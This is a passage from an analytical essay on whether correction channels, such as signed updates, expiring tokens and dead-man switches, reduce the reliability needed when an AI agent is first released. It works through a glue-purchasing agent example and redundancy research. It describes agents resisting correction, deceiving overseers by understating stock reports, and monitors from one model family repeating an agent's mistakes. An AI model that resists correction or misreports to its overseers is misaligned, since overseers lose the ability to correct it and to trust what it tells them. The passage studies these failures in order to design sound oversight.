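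The same caution applies to having one AI watch another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with more accurate models, and with models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. If the monitor and the purchasing agent belong to one model family, the monitor may well repeat the agent's mistake and approve the nightly glue order. Counting the drums of glue avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

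### Where the model is too kind or too harsh

The model assumes that each release has the same independent chance of failing. This is too optimistic, because a first failure suggests that something is wrong with how the developer builds agents, so the next release may be more likely to fail. If every release after a first failure had a 50% chance of failing, the tolerable failure rate for the first release would drop from 3.4% to 2.2%. The model also assumes that the developer keeps trying until it succeeds or suffers a final loss. A sensible developer would give up after several failures, which would lower both its chance of success and its chance of a final loss.

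It also assumes that the developer learns nothing from a failure, which makes it slightly too pessimistic. Even if the developer learned enough from one recovered failure that the second release couldn't fail, the tolerable rate would rise only from 3.4% to 3.5%. Second failures are rare at these rates, and most of the risk comes from not recovering from the first. Learning matters much more to a developer whose releases often fail, or who can apply a lesson from one workshop to ten thousand others.

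Learning can also go wrong. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* warns that retraining can remove a bad behaviour but leave its cause in place. When that happens, the next failure is harder to notice, so q falls from one release to the next.

The third assumption, that a recovered failure does no irreversible harm before the stop, is too optimistic and probably the most misleading of the three. Nobody can take back the code that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face, for example. The tolerable rate falls from 3.4% to 2.7% if one recovered failure in ten has already done unacceptable damage, and to about 1.5% if half have.

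The channel might also cause a disaster, through a forged update or a genuine one that breaks a working agent. Knight and Leveson mention that backups can lower a system's reliability because they add parts that can fail. If the channel irrecoverably ruins one good release in 200, that alone uses up half the permitted 1%.

| Change to the mixed example | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
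| First failure teaches the developer everything | 3.5% |
| One recovered failure in ten has already done irreversible harm | 2.7% |
| Every later release has a 50% chance of failing | 2.2% |
| Channel ruins one good release in 200 | 1.7% |

The correction for learning adds 0.1 percentage points, while each of the other corrections subtracts between 0.7 and 1.7. A realistic channel therefore removes less of the burden than the basic formula implies, but it still removes some in every row.

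### What still has to be right at release

A developer can postpone many decisions if it has a good channel. The purchasing agent's reorder levels, its choice of suppliers and its manner in emails can all be wrong at first. The following can't wait:

- **The channel's own parts.** The updater needs the right public keys and a place where the agent can't alter it. As *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues, a fault in the repair equipment brings the one-shot problem straight back.
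- **Whether to publish the weights.** A developer can release them later, but it can't recall them.
- **What the agent needs from others.** If it starts with permanent passwords or money of its own, the company may have nothing left to withhold. It is much easier to issue permissions that expire from the first day.
- **Who may correct it.** This includes who takes over the keys if the vendor goes bankrupt.
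- **How anyone will notice a fault.** The developer never recovers from a failure that nobody sees, so for those failures q is zero. The company needs a record of purchases that the agent can't edit.
- **How much harm it can do before a stop.** Spending limits and delivery delays have to match the time people take to notice and decide.
- **What happens when it stops.** Somebody has to know which orders to let through and how to buy screws without the agent.
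- **Enough honesty not to undermine correction.** An agent that deceives the people in charge can prevent a stop without touching the switch.

The last item is the hardest because no checklist can confirm it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the original idea of corrigibility as one in which the agent understands that it may be flawed, and must keep that understanding as it tries to correct flaws in its own thinking. Even this smaller target has to be met on the first try.

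Developers can depend less on the agent's goodwill by choosing channels that need little cooperation from it. A wholesaler can refuse expired tokens, a chip can halt without a licence, and a dead-man switch can run on equipment outside the agent's control, all without the agent's goodwill. Signed updates need some, since the model still has to follow them. An order that the model must obey depends entirely on goodwill. If expiring tokens raised recovery from resisting agents from 15% to 60%, the tolerable rate in the mixed example would rise from 3.4% to 4.9%.

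However, the agent's goodwill can matter again at an earlier step. Suppose the purchasing manager renews the token each week after reading a stock report that the agent wrote. The renewal then depends on the agent's honesty, even though the wholesaler's check doesn't, and an agent that understates the glue stock will keep a valid token. The manager can avoid this by relying on the clerk's count, which is as independent of the agent as the switch is.

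### Does a channel make developers less careful?

A developer that knows it can correct an agent later may test it less beforehand. If a failure only results in surplus glue, it can make sense to release a useful agent sooner and accept a failure rate of 3% instead of 1%. The danger is that the developer cuts testing so much that the channel can't make up for the additional failures.

Suppose a developer's drills use only planted honest errors and show an 85.5% recovery rate. The formula then allows a failure rate of 6.5%, and the developer cuts its testing until it reaches that rate. If a fifth of the failures actually involve resistance, the chance of final failure is about 2%, twice what it would have been with no channel and the original failure rate of 1%. If all of them involve resistance, the chance is 5.6%. If the developer had kept its failure rate at 1%, the channel would have cut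 the chance of final failure to about 0.3% with a fifth of failures involving resistance.

Advocates of multi-version software, cited by Knight and Leveson, have proposed this kind of saving before. They argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because a vote among the versions would catch the mistakes, and that the money saved on checking would help pay for the extra versions. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These proposals assumed that the versions would fail independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment found that they did not.

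In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied a similar effect in security and warned against the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Extra guards can fail together from a common cause, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The third effect is the one to fear with correction channels, because a developer that expects to be able to call its agents back might release them earlier or give them larger budgets.

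*Redundancy and Reliability* shows that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable than one with fewer. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, suggested that a person's effort depends on how reliable the backups seem, and studied this with a routine error-checking task. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the problem extended to virtually any system where managers assign people to safety-critical tasks, because people, unlike spare parts, affect how well their colleagues work.

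Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported only two of Sagan's three mechanisms. None of this work studied AI developers, and the engineers who ran Viking 1 stayed careful about their radio link for years. Still, CrowdStrike released its faulty update partly because staff trusted the tool meant to check it, so the habit of relying on another check is not limited to guards.

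A developer can decide whether an agent is ready for release without counting on the correction channel. The channel then adds a margin of safety but doesn't let the developer release sooner. This rule would be excessive for an agent that buys screws, but it is safer for an agent that could do irreversible harm. Otherwise, the developer would be relaxing its standards based on a recovery rate measured only on agents that didn't resist correction.
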